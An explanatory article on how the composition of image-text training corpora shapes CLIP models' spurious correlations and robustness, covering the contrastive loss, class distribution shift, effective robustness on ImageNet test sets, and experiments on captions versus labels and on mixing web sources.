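# How the make-up of image-text training data causes spurious correlations, and the role of class distribution shift

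## Image-text corpora, shortcuts and class distribution shift

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a method for training a neural network to match images with text. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021). The network learns from images and captions already on the web, about 400 million pairs in OpenAI's case, so nobody has to label images by hand. Once trained, it can sort images into any categories a user names in ordinary words. Researchers now use "CLIP" for both the method and OpenAI's own models.

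Image-text pairs from the web contain both meaningful and accidental regularities. For example, some animals may appear in cartoons far more often than others, and some products may nearly always appear on a white background. When a feature occurs with a class in the training data but doesn't define it, the association is a *spurious correlation*, and a model that relies on it has learned a *shortcut*. The shortcut works on images that resemble the training data but fails on images where the correlation doesn't hold. The shortcuts a model can learn depend on the *composition* of its data, meaning the proportions of sources, image styles, classes and caption types. Several research groups have therefore trained CLIP models on datasets with deliberately varied composition to find out how much composition explains the models' behaviour on unfamiliar images, and what role uneven class frequencies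 play.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a long list of numbers), and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. Both vectors have length one, so their dot product measures how closely their directions match. Training moves the vectors of a true image-caption pair closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes the task as choosing which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets came with a given image.

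For a batch of N pairs, write uᵢ for the vector of image i and vⱼ for the vector of caption j. Their score is sᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ / τ, where the number τ, the temperature, controls how sharply differences in similarity count. The contrastive loss is then

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image i. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption i. Three invented pairs, with invented scores, make a small example:

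| | "a photo of a dog" | "a photo of a cat" | "a sketch of a horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Photograph of a cat | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Sketch of a horse | 0 | 0 | 3 |

For the dog photograph, the right caption gets a probability of e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.84, which gives a loss of 0.17. The loss is also 0.17 for the cat photograph and 0.09 for the horse sketch, so the average is about 0.14. The caption-to-image direction gives the same average because the table is symmetric. A model that guessed at random among the three captions would have a loss of log 3, or 1.10.

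Zero-shot classification uses the trained model without further training. To tell dogs from cats, a user writes one text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns each into a vector. The model then scores a new image against both vectors and returns the class with the higher score. Researchers usually write many templates for each class, average the text vectors and rescale the average to length one, as in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025).

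How the model classifies an image depends on which labels the user supplies. In one of OpenAI's tests, the labels included terms such as "criminal" and "animal", and the model assigned about 32% of pictures of people aged 20 or under to one of those categories. After the testers added the label "child", the share fell to about 9%. The classification depends at least as much on the training pairs, which are the model's only source of information about what a class looks like and how common it is.

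### What the corpora contain

OpenAI never released its 400 million image-text pairs, so most research on dataset composition uses public corpora. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compares six of these, and the table draws mainly on its descriptions. Alt-text is the description a web page supplies for an image, such as for screen readers, and Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages.

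| Corpus | Source | Size (pairs) | Caption type | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | About 100M items; CLIP studies use a 15M subset | Users' titles and descriptions | Subset keeps English text |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | Web pages | About 3M | Alt-text, with names turned into general terms | Strict automatic cleaning |
| Conceptual Captions 12M | Web pages | 12M | Alt-text | Looser automatic cleaning |
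| RedCaps | 350 Reddit forums, 2008–2020 | 12M | Post titles | Hand-picked forums, mostly photographs, few of people |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5M in English, as used by Nguyen and colleagues | Captions printed with the images | English only |
| Shutterstock | Stock-image site, 2021 | 15M | The site's own captions | None reported |
| LAION | Common Crawl, 2014–2021 | 400M to 5B, by release | Alt-text | CLIP similarity of at least 0.3 in the 400M release |
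| DataComp | Common Crawl | Pool of 12.8B; 1.4B in its main selected set | Alt-text | Selected set uses CLIP similarity and closeness to ImageNet images |

One abbreviation causes confusion. OpenAI called its private dataset WIT too, for WebImageText, and it has nothing to do with the Wikipedia corpus.

These corpora differ in several ways at once. RedCaps and Shutterstock, for example, have different photographers, subjects, caption styles and shares of drawings, so a difference between models trained on them could have many causes. Filtering also affects a corpus's make-up. LAION's creators used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to score how well each image matched its text, and discarded pairs that scored below a threshold. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that this ties OpenCLIP, the open reimplementation trained on LAION, closely to the original CLIP. If the original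 model relied on a shortcut when scoring, pairs that fit the shortcut were more likely to be kept.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

*Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on models that fail for particular subgroups, defines a spurious correlation as a correlation between a label y and an attribute a that holds in the training distribution but not in the test distribution. Its example is chest X-rays, where a diagnosis can be correlated with the patient's age, the scanning position or the font of the text on the film. In image-text data, the attribute may be a background, a printed word or a *domain* (a group of images that share a style, such as photographs or sketches).

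Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, wrote the same idea in probabilities. They divide an image x into core features, which belong to the class, and attributes, which do not. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a class into three factors:

P(y | x) = [ P(x_core | y) / P(x_core) ] × [ P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core) ] × P(y)

The left factor is the real evidence, such as the shape of the animal. The middle factor is what the attribute adds, and P(y) is how common the class is. A spurious correlation exists when the middle factor is far above 1 in training for some class and attribute but equals 1 in the test data.

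If a corpus has equal numbers of dog and cat images, and 10% of the dog images but only 1% of the cat images are sketches, then sketches make up 5.5% of the corpus. Ignoring the animal's shape, the middle factor for "dog" and "sketch", P(sketch | dog) / P(sketch), is 0.10 / 0.055 = 1.82, which raises the probability of a dog from 0.50 to 0.91. In a test set of sketches with equal numbers of dogs and cats, the rule "a sketch is a dog" is right half the time.

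Spurious correlations occur in the data, and a model that relies on one has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In the notation above, a model has a shortcut if its estimate of P(y | x_core, a) changes when a changes and x_core stays fixed, and this dependence on a helped in training but misleads in the test. Correlated data need not produce a shortcut, because a model may recognize the animal's shape so well that the style does not improve its predictions.

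The contrastive loss does not prevent shortcuts, because it falls whenever any feature of the image helps to identify the caption. Suppose a model has learned only to tell drawings from photographs, and captions that mention a sketch from captions that mention a photo. In the three-pair example, it matches the horse with certainty but gives equal probability to the dog and the cat. Its loss is (0.69 + 0.69 + 0) / 3 = 0.46, which is more than halfway from random guessing to a perfect score, even though the model has not learned to distinguish animals.

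How much such a feature lowers the loss depends on the composition of the batch. When captions always reveal the style, recognizing it lowers the average loss by the entropy of the style, which measures how evenly the styles are mixed. The reduction is 0.69 if half of the pairs are drawings and 0.06 if one in a hundred is. When captions never mention style, recognizing it helps only if style predicts the words they do contain, including the class name. If captions contain only class names, the reduction is zero when every style has the same class proportions, and it grows as those proportions differ more between styles.

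Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested the general mechanism by adding meaningless identifiers to images and their matching captions in two standard caption datasets, Flickr30k and MS-COCO. They then fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both models mainly learned the identifiers and neglected much of the content that images and captions shared. Two methods for reducing shortcuts helped only in part. The experiment shows that models trained with this kind of loss can rely on shortcuts, but not how often they do so on ordinary web data, because the planted identifiers are easier to detect and more reliable than most accidental correlations there.

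A model tested zero-shot can't learn shortcuts from the benchmark's training data, because it never trains on that data. To measure the effect of such training, OpenAI fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, while average accuracy on seven related datasets did not improve. Radford and colleagues cautioned that a zero-shot model can still exploit a spurious correlation that its web data and the benchmark share. This raises the benchmark score, so the shortcut can't be detected from that score alone.

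### Three meanings of class distribution shift

Researchers use "class distribution shift" for three different properties of data, only one of which is enough to make a style correlate with a class.

Class distribution shift can mean that two corpora, A and B, have different overall class frequencies, P_A(y) ≠ P_B(y). Suppose the animal images in A are 80% dogs and 20% cats, those in B are half dogs and half cats, and 5% of the images of each animal in each corpus are sketches. A model trained on A will probably recognize cats less well than a model trained on B. In both corpora, whether an image is a sketch is unrelated to which animal it shows. Real web corpora differ in the frequencies of thousands of classes, a few very common and most rare.

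The term can also mean that class proportions differ between the training and test data, so that P_train(y) ≠ P_test(y). *Mind the GAP* calls this a class shift. Yang and colleagues speak of class imbalance when the classes are skewed in the training data and even in the test data. The skew acts through the factor P(y) in their formula, so a model trained mostly on images of dogs leans towards "dog" whenever an image is unclear, whether it is a photograph or a sketch.

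The remaining use concerns domains within one corpus, where class frequencies can differ between styles, so that P(y | sketch) ≠ P(y | photograph). By Bayes' theorem, P(y | domain) / P(y) = P(domain | y) / P(domain), which is the middle factor of Yang and colleagues' formula without conditioning on the core features. Style is then evidence for the class, and a model can lower its loss by using it. Kempf and colleagues suspected an extreme form of this in their own models: a model whose training data includes sketches of only some classes may learn that every sketch belongs to one of those classes.

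Pooling corpora from different domains can create a spurious correlation between domain and class if their class distributions differ. Suppose corpus A consists of photographs, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, and corpus B consists of the same number of sketches, 20% of dogs and 80% of cats. The pool contains as many dogs as cats, so a check of the overall counts would show no imbalance, but a model could identify the animal correctly 80% of the time from style alone.

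All three are facts about counts, unlike a change in how a class looks, P(x | y). A model trained on equal numbers of dog and cat photographs may fail on equal numbers of dog and cat sketches. The model may not have learned to recognize a drawn cat, and class frequencies cannot explain the failure because they match. A fall in accuracy on sketches is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut until someone has counted the classes within each style of the training data.

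### Effective robustness and the ImageNet test sets

Most experiments on CLIP's composition measure their outcome against ImageNet, a collection of labelled images whose standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Five further test sets keep ImageNet's classes, or some of them, and change the images:

- ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure as closely as possible.
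- ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-R contains *renditions*, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 classes.
- ObjectNet shows real objects against varied backgrounds, at odd angles and from odd viewpoints; 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-A contains images of 200 classes from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, all of which a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, had got wrong.

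These datasets test for different shortcuts. A model that relies on photographic texture should be less accurate on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and one that relies on familiar backgrounds should be less accurate on ObjectNet.

Raw accuracy on these sets is a poor measure of robustness, because a better classifier usually does better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is ahead on the shifted test by a point, although the shift costs it 14 points and the first model only 5. To separate the two things they defined *effective robustness*:

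ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f))

Here f is the model under test, and β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated β from 78 models trained on ImageNet without special measures for robustness. The accuracies of these models lie close to a straight line after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The fit is almost perfect for ImageNet-V2 and good for ObjectNet. ImageNet-A needs a bent line because its makers chose images to make one particular model fail. Where a test set has fewer classes than ImageNet, Taori and colleagues also computed ImageNet accuracy on those classes alone, so that both accuracies cover the same classes.

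Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. For example, at an ImageNet accuracy of 75%, the expected ImageNet-V2 accuracy β is 63% and a CLIP model reaches 69%, so its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 percentage points.

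A model with positive effective robustness may still rely on shortcuts. High effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch may mean that the model doesn't depend on style, or only that its training data contained many sketches. Researchers call the second possibility *domain contamination*, and it is hard to rule out for a corpus like LAION, which contains many renditions. Effective robustness is also averaged over classes, so it can mask a shortcut that severely reduces accuracy on a few of them. Some studies therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and spurious feature.

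### Why experiments hold the size fixed

Testing a data source by adding it to the training set changes several things at once, and any of them could explain an improvement. For example, adding two million sketches to ten million photographs makes the dataset 20% larger and raises the share of sketches from zero to one in six. It also shifts the class frequencies if the sketches cover different classes from the photographs.

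Differences in dataset size matter less when measuring effective robustness than when measuring accuracy. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work, including that of Taori and colleagues, in which training on a random subset of a dataset changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. A large dataset also does not guarantee robustness. Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of −0.23 points for a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google's internal JFT collection. Dataset size still affects accuracy and the number of examples a model sees of a rare combination, such as a sketched tractor, so a study that reports either needs to compare datasets of equal size.

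Researchers have three main remedies. Replacement removes as many image-text pairs as it adds. Nguyen and colleagues did this when they compared 15 million pairs from one source with a mixture of 7.5 million from each of two. Proportional subsampling shrinks all domains by about the same factor and keeps the class mix within each. Kempf and colleagues used it to make room for new styles. Frequency matching draws pairs from one corpus so that the sample's class counts match those of another corpus.

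None of these methods fully isolates a single cause. Adding sketches to a corpus of fixed size means removing other images, so the measured effect is the benefit of the sketches minus the value of the images they replaced. Proportional subsampling preserves any link between style and class in the sources. Frequency matching across a whole corpus equalises P(y) but does not constrain P(y | domain), so a corpus with matched class totals can still contain sketches of dogs and none of cats.

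## Training on the same images with captions or with class labels

An ordinary image classifier learns from class labels, usually ImageNet's, whereas CLIP learns from captions on a larger and more varied collection of web images. When OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP was unusually robust, any of these differences could have been the reason. Fang and colleagues tested five candidate causes in 2022.

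| Candidate cause | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Earlier tests on random subsets of a dataset | No change in effective robustness |
| Training distribution | Models trained on ImageNet and on YFCC | Higher effective robustness with YFCC |
| Captions during training | Captions and class labels on the same images | No gain from captions |
| Text prompts at test time | One trained CLIP model with many prompts | No real gain from any prompt |
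| Contrastive loss | Image-only contrastive models trained on ImageNet | Little or no effective robustness |

Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred combinations of class names and prompt templates, including templates made of random words. Some combinations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering ImageNet accuracy, and mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses had the same effect. To test the role of the training loss, they evaluated SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which learn by comparing images with one another and use no text. They had to build new datasets to separate the effect of captions from that of the training distribution.

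### How ImageNet-Captions was built

A fair comparison of training on captions and training on class labels needs images that have both a caption and a reliable label. ImageNet supplies only labels, but many of its images came from Flickr, and a 2011 release lists the web addresses of ImageNet images. Fang and colleagues began with 14.2 million addresses and kept those that led to Flickr and belonged to the 1,000 standard classes, which left 642,147 images. Flickr still held the title, description and tags for these. After discarding images outside the standard training set and text with offensive language, they had 463,622 images with their original text, and they named this dataset ImageNet-Captions.

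The text resembles ordinary web captions. For example, one photograph labelled "payphone" is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The class name appears in the title of 52% of the images, the description of 29% and the tags of 74%. It appears in at least one of the three for 94% of the images, so a model given all the text nearly always receives the class name. Half of the captions have 17 words or fewer, and about 90% are in English.

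### Captions against labels on ImageNet photographs

Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP model on these images and captions, and a classifier on the images and labels. Both used a ResNet-50 as the image encoder. They also trained classifiers on smaller, class-balanced subsets, which makes it possible to compare models of similar ImageNet accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
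|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Classifier, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Classifier, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

When trained on all the images, the classifier was far more accurate than CLIP on every test set. Compared with the two classifiers closest to it in ImageNet accuracy, CLIP scored between them on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, slightly below both on ImageNet-Sketch, and slightly above both on ObjectNet. Captions therefore gave no consistent advantage, and neither kind of model was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

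Fang and colleagues tested whether 460,000 captions were too few for a model to learn language well. They trained a new image encoder with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million pairs. ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3% when they kept the text encoder fixed, but effective robustness did not improve. In another run, they replaced every caption with a template such as "A photo of a payphone". Accuracy rose to 50.5%, slightly above the classifier's, again without a gain in robustness. A model trained with the contrastive loss can evidently learn these classes well, so most of the accuracy gap came from the Flickr text.

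In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) re-examined the ImageNet-Captions models and also found no effective robustness. But the models represented many distinct visual concepts, as robust CLIP models do, and Crabbé and colleagues suspect this comes from learning from language. If so, captions changed what the models learned without making them more robust on these test sets.

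A weakness of the experiment is its low accuracy, only 2.7% on sketches, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. Trends among weak models also may not continue among strong ones. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* and reduced the task to 100 classes, on which both methods can do well. They added more than 50,000 images to ImageNet-Captions to balance those classes, and drew further images from OpenImages, LAION and YFCC. Captions gave no robustness advantage at any dataset size. With 2.4 million images, a ResNet-50 trained on labels was about as robust on these classes as OpenAI's CLIP model of the same type. They measured average accuracy on the shifted test sets, not effective robustness, so their result supports the finding about captions by a different measure.

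### Turning YFCC's captions into labels

The reverse experiment removes most of the language from a corpus on which CLIP does become more robust than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues searched the titles and descriptions of the 14.8 million images in YFCC-15M for ImageNet class names. If an image's text named exactly one class, they used that class as its label, and they discarded the rest. The resulting dataset, YFCC-15M-Cls (YFCC-Classification), has 1,694,125 images, or 11.4% of the original. It covers 953 classes, which range in size from one image to 280,351.

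A classifier trained on these images alone reached at most 5.7% on ImageNet, too low for a useful comparison with CLIP. Fang and colleagues therefore started from a SimCLR model already trained on all the YFCC-15M images without their text. SimCLR makes two randomly altered versions of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and learns to match them. After further training on the labels, this model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, while a CLIP model of the same architecture, trained on all the captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, although the SimCLR-based classifier used captions only as a source of class names.

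For the labelled model, Fang and colleagues sampled the classes evenly in the labelling stage instead of keeping their natural proportions. An earlier version without even sampling scored 15.0% instead of 32.1%. CLIP learned from the corpus as it was, so the two models differed in effective class frequencies as well as in supervision.

*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP and DINO, another method that learns from images alone, on the same 10 million DataComp images, then fitted a simple classifier to each model's features. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNet-V2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%, so both lost about 13 points. Captions helped with fine distinctions, as CLIP identified 74.7% of car models and DINO 54.1%. In a comparison of image pairs, DINO responded more to colour and style, and CLIP more to the type of object and to printed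 text. The two models may therefore rely on different shortcuts even though their losses on ImageNet-V2 were similar.

### What fixed images leave open

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness, and that captions help indirectly, by making it easy to collect varied images without labelling them. Their experiments support ranking the training distribution first among the five candidate explanations. They do not show which property of the distribution matters, because YFCC and ImageNet differ in backgrounds, styles and class frequencies at the same time.

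The ImageNet-Captions comparison also cannot measure the effect of class distribution shift, because both models train on the same images. For both models, a given class appears equally often with each background and has the same share of photographs and drawings. If dogs appear mostly on grass, both models can learn grass as a shortcut, so equal robustness may mean that both learned it or that neither did. The comparison shows only whether captions change how a model uses the correlations in a given set of images.

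ImageNet-Captions also consists mostly of natural images (photographs, or pictures that keep a photograph's texture), so there are few styles for its captions to distinguish. When Kempf and colleagues trained on photographs together with styles such as clipart, paintings and sketches, CLIP was slightly but consistently more robust than classifiers trained on labels. The advantage was clearer when the training data contained some classes in the test style. When that style was missing, classifiers sometimes matched CLIP.

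Even the claim about the training distribution depends on how one measures robustness. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, pointed out that ImageNet accuracy is a home test for ImageNet models but not for models trained on YFCC. A YFCC model scores lower on it, so the baseline predicts a low shifted accuracy, which the model then exceeds. When they used a test set drawn from YFCC as the reference instead, the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust. They proposed predicting the shifted accuracy from both scores:

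ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f), acc_YFCC(f))

Here β is a plane fitted to the accuracies after the usual logit transformation. Under this measure, the average effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77 percentage points. For models trained on LAION, with a LAION test set in place of YFCC's, it fell from 5.96 to zero. For the YFCC-trained CLIP models from the source that Fang and colleagues had used for their baseline, it fell from 5.35 to −1.34. The objection has little bearing on the comparison on ImageNet-Captions, where both models have the same training images. It does weaken the inference that training on YFCC produces more robust models than training on ImageNet, because part of the apparent gain comes from ImageNet models' advantage on their own test.

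### When captions help

In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model learns better features from images with captions than from images alone. They trained CLIP and SimCLR on the same images, with the same image encoder and image alterations. They froze each model, fitted a simple classifier to its features for each of 12 other recognition tasks, and averaged the accuracies.

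Whether CLIP outperformed SimCLR depended on the captions. MS-COCO's captions were written by paid annotators, who were told to describe the important parts of each image. With about 120,000 of these images, CLIP averaged 57.5% and SimCLR 56.0%. Sampling at random from all five COCO captions for each image raised CLIP to 61.3%. With 100,000 images from YFCC, where people seldom restate what the photograph shows, CLIP averaged 34.7% and SimCLR 55.5%. Santurkar and colleagues then replaced the YFCC captions with descriptions from BLIP, a captioning model, and CLIP rose to 54.8% on the same images. Using five BLIP captions per image raised it to 58.8%.

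They also made artificial COCO captions from lists of the objects in each image. CLIP averaged 59.2% when the captions listed every object and always used the same word for each type of object, but 56.6% when they left objects out and varied the words. More data can partly make up for poor captions. CLIP overtook SimCLR at roughly 50,000 images on COCO, 200,000 on Conceptual Captions and 500,000 on YFCC.

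Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, give a mathematical account of how captions could weaken a shortcut. In their simplified model, an image has a core feature z_core, such as the appearance of a cow, and a spurious feature z_spu, such as grass. Let y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let a be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The core feature is y plus random variation with variance σ², because cows differ a lot. The spurious feature stays close to a, because grass looks much the same everywhere. In training, the background matches the animal with a probability p close to 1. If captions describe everything in the image, CLIP's score for class y′ is approximately

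s(y′) ≈ y′ [ (1 + σ²) z_core + (2p − 1) z_spu ]

The weight on z_core includes an extra σ² because the contrastive loss also separates each cow image from the captions of other cows, so the model learns features that differ between cows. If captions give only the class and the background, the weight falls to 1. Suppose σ = 1 and a cow stands on sand, so that z_spu is about −1. With full captions, the model is right when 2z_core − 1 > 0, which happens 69% of the time. With the plainer captions, it is right when z_core > 1, which happens 50% of the time. A classifier trained on class labels is right at most 33% of the time in the same setting.

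Captions can also help a model separate a class from a feature that often appears with it, by mentioning that class in images of something else. If most photographs of trees show green leaves, a classifier may treat green as part of being a tree. A photograph of a wolf in front of bare trees doesn't help the classifier, because the label is only "wolf". A caption that mentions the trees gives CLIP evidence that trees need not be green. Captions that contain only the class label don't have this advantage over ordinary classification.

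Xue and colleagues tested the first mechanism on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. In training, 99.5% of the digits from 0 to 4 had a blue background and 99.5% of those from 5 to 9 had a red one, but the colours were random in the test. The captions were short lists of numbers that identified either the exact digit or only its group, and either the exact shade or only its group. The contrastive model was more robust than a classifier when captions identified the digit. Its robustness fell sharply when they were vague about the digit, but detail about the shade made almost no difference.

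Xue and colleagues' evidence from real images is weaker. On COCO and Conceptual Captions, CLIP training was more robust than training on labels, and reducing the captions to labels removed some of the advantage. But in these tests they trained only small networks on top of OpenAI's frozen CLIP encoders, so the tests can't separate the effect of captions from that of OpenAI's training data.

### How far the results conflict

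The results of Santurkar and colleagues and Fang and colleagues are compatible because the two studies test different things. Santurkar and colleagues compare training with captions to training on images alone, and measure how useful the features are for new tasks. Fang and colleagues compare captions with class labels, and measure accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet. Captions can improve the features without improving effective robustness, which excludes any gain that accompanies higher ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet-Captions also has fewer than 500,000 images and uses text from Flickr, and Santurkar and colleagues would expect captions to help little under those conditions.

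Xue and colleagues dispute the claim that captions contribute little, and they too measure accuracy on shifted ImageNet test sets. Both positions could be right if Flickr captions contain too little detail about how objects look. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that fuller captions on ImageNet-Captions made CLIP's predictions less biased by class frequency, which offers some support for this explanation.

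A more direct test supports Fang and colleagues. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, trained CLIP from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes and found no change when they combined BLIP descriptions with the Flickr titles. On images from OpenImages, a less carefully filtered collection, captions that combined titles, BLIP descriptions and human annotations improved performance by 10%. When Feuer and colleagues removed every word except the class names and prompts from the ImageNet captions, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6% on the ordinary test and from 21.7% to 17.7% on the shifted ones. The ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy stayed at about 0.37, so the additional words made the model more accurate but hardly changed how much of its accuracy survived the shift.

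In the same study, Feuer and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on labels derived from captions. These classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP when both were trained on LAION or Conceptual Captions 12M, but always less robust when both were trained on YFCC.

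## Mixing six web sources within a budget of 15 million pairs

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to the training distribution, but they compared only two image-text datasets, one with fewer than half a million images. Nguyen and colleagues widened the comparison to six web sources with at least five million pairs each: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions 12M, RedCaps, Shutterstock and WIT, the Wikipedia corpus. They wanted to know how much a model's robustness depends on the source of its training data, and whether training on a mixture gives a model the strengths of every source.

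### Six sources on four test sets

Nguyen and colleagues trained all the models from scratch with a ResNet-50 image encoder, in most runs on no more than about 15 million pairs. For each source, they varied the number of pairs and the length of training to get models of different accuracy, then plotted accuracy on each shifted test set against ImageNet accuracy. After a probit transformation, which stretches the ends of the scale much as the logit does, the models from one source lie close to a straight line. Adding data raises a model's accuracy but keeps it on the same line, so sources of different sizes, such as WIT with 5 million pairs and LAION with 15.5 million, can still be compared.

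| Test set | Sources with the highest effective robustness |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | No clear difference between the six |
| ImageNet-R | LAION, Conceptual Captions 12M and Shutterstock |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Shutterstock |
| ObjectNet | RedCaps |

No source was best on every test set, and carefully edited Wikipedia did not reliably produce more robust models than sources with minimal filtering. The sources' content seems to explain some of the ranking. Shutterstock has many vector drawings and icons, which resemble sketches, and RedCaps consists mostly of Reddit users' own photographs, which may resemble ObjectNet's pictures of real objects. Nguyen and colleagues did not test these explanations. Testing only on ImageNet-V2 would have suggested that the choice of source hardly matters.

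The sources also differed in how quickly models improved with more data. Nguyen and colleagues drew random subsets of 1 million to 15 million pairs and averaged the errors over three runs. LAION and Conceptual Captions 12M had similar effective robustness on every test but behaved differently when the subsets were small. Two sources can therefore give the same robustness at a given accuracy even if one needs more pairs to reach it.

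### Mixing YFCC and LAION

Nguyen and colleagues first used YFCC and LAION to test whether a mixture combines the strengths of its sources. They trained models on 15 million pairs from YFCC, 15 million from LAION, or a mixture of the same size, with 7.5 million pairs drawn at random from each. On tests where the two sources led to different robustness, such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the line for the mixture fell between the other two. Its effective robustness was therefore lower than that of a model trained only on the better source.

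They then varied the proportions while keeping the total at 15 million pairs. As the share of LAION rose, the line moved gradually from YFCC's position to LAION's. No proportion put the mixture above both sources.

Because the total size was fixed, the drop could have come from losing half of the LAION pairs rather than from adding YFCC. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on all the data from both sources, about 30 million pairs. Its line nearly coincided with that of the 7.5 + 7.5 million mixture, even though its training data included every LAION pair. Robustness therefore depended on each source's share of the data rather than the number of pairs from it. They call this effect *dilution*, meaning that adding data from a less robust source lowers the robustness that the better source would give alone.

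Dilution lowers the line of sketch accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, but extra data can still make a model more accurate on both. A model trained on 30 million mixed pairs may classify more sketches correctly than one trained on 15 million pairs from the better source, because it is further up its line. It would still do worse on sketches than a model trained on the better source with the same ImageNet accuracy.

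Mixtures of YFCC and RedCaps showed the same pattern, as did a mixture of all six sources with 2.7 million pairs from each. On each test, the six-source mixture was less robust than the best single source for that test. Nguyen and colleagues also found dilution in ordinary image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, two collections of small images in the same ten classes, with the total fixed at 50,000 images. The effect therefore does not require captions or the contrastive loss.

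Shi and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of ImageNet with either YFCC or LAION. With ImageNet accuracy as the only reference, models trained on ImageNet and YFCC together had an average effective robustness of 0.73 percentage points, between −1.57 for ImageNet models and 2.59 for YFCC models. With two reference tests, the average for the mixtures was −0.03. Part of the apparent dilution can therefore come from the advantage that training on ImageNet gives a model on the ImageNet test, which models trained on the mixtures partly share.

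This objection is weaker for the six web sources, none of which is ImageNet. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the home advantage was visible on ImageNet-V2, where the ImageNet models averaged −1.23 and the YFCC models 1.69. If one of the six sources were much closer to ImageNet than the rest, it should also have fallen below them on ImageNet-V2, but all six fell on the same line there. The objection still has some force because nobody built a matching reference test for each of the six sources.

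### Predicting a mixture without training on it

Six sources can form 57 combinations of two or more, even before anyone varies the proportions, and each normally needs its own training run. Nguyen and colleagues found a way to estimate a mixture's robustness without training a model on it. They averaged the logits of a model trained on YFCC and one trained on LAION, both from the same stage of training. Logits are the scores a model gives to the classes before it turns them into probabilities. With equal weights, the averaged predictions fell on the same line as a single model trained on equal parts of both sources.

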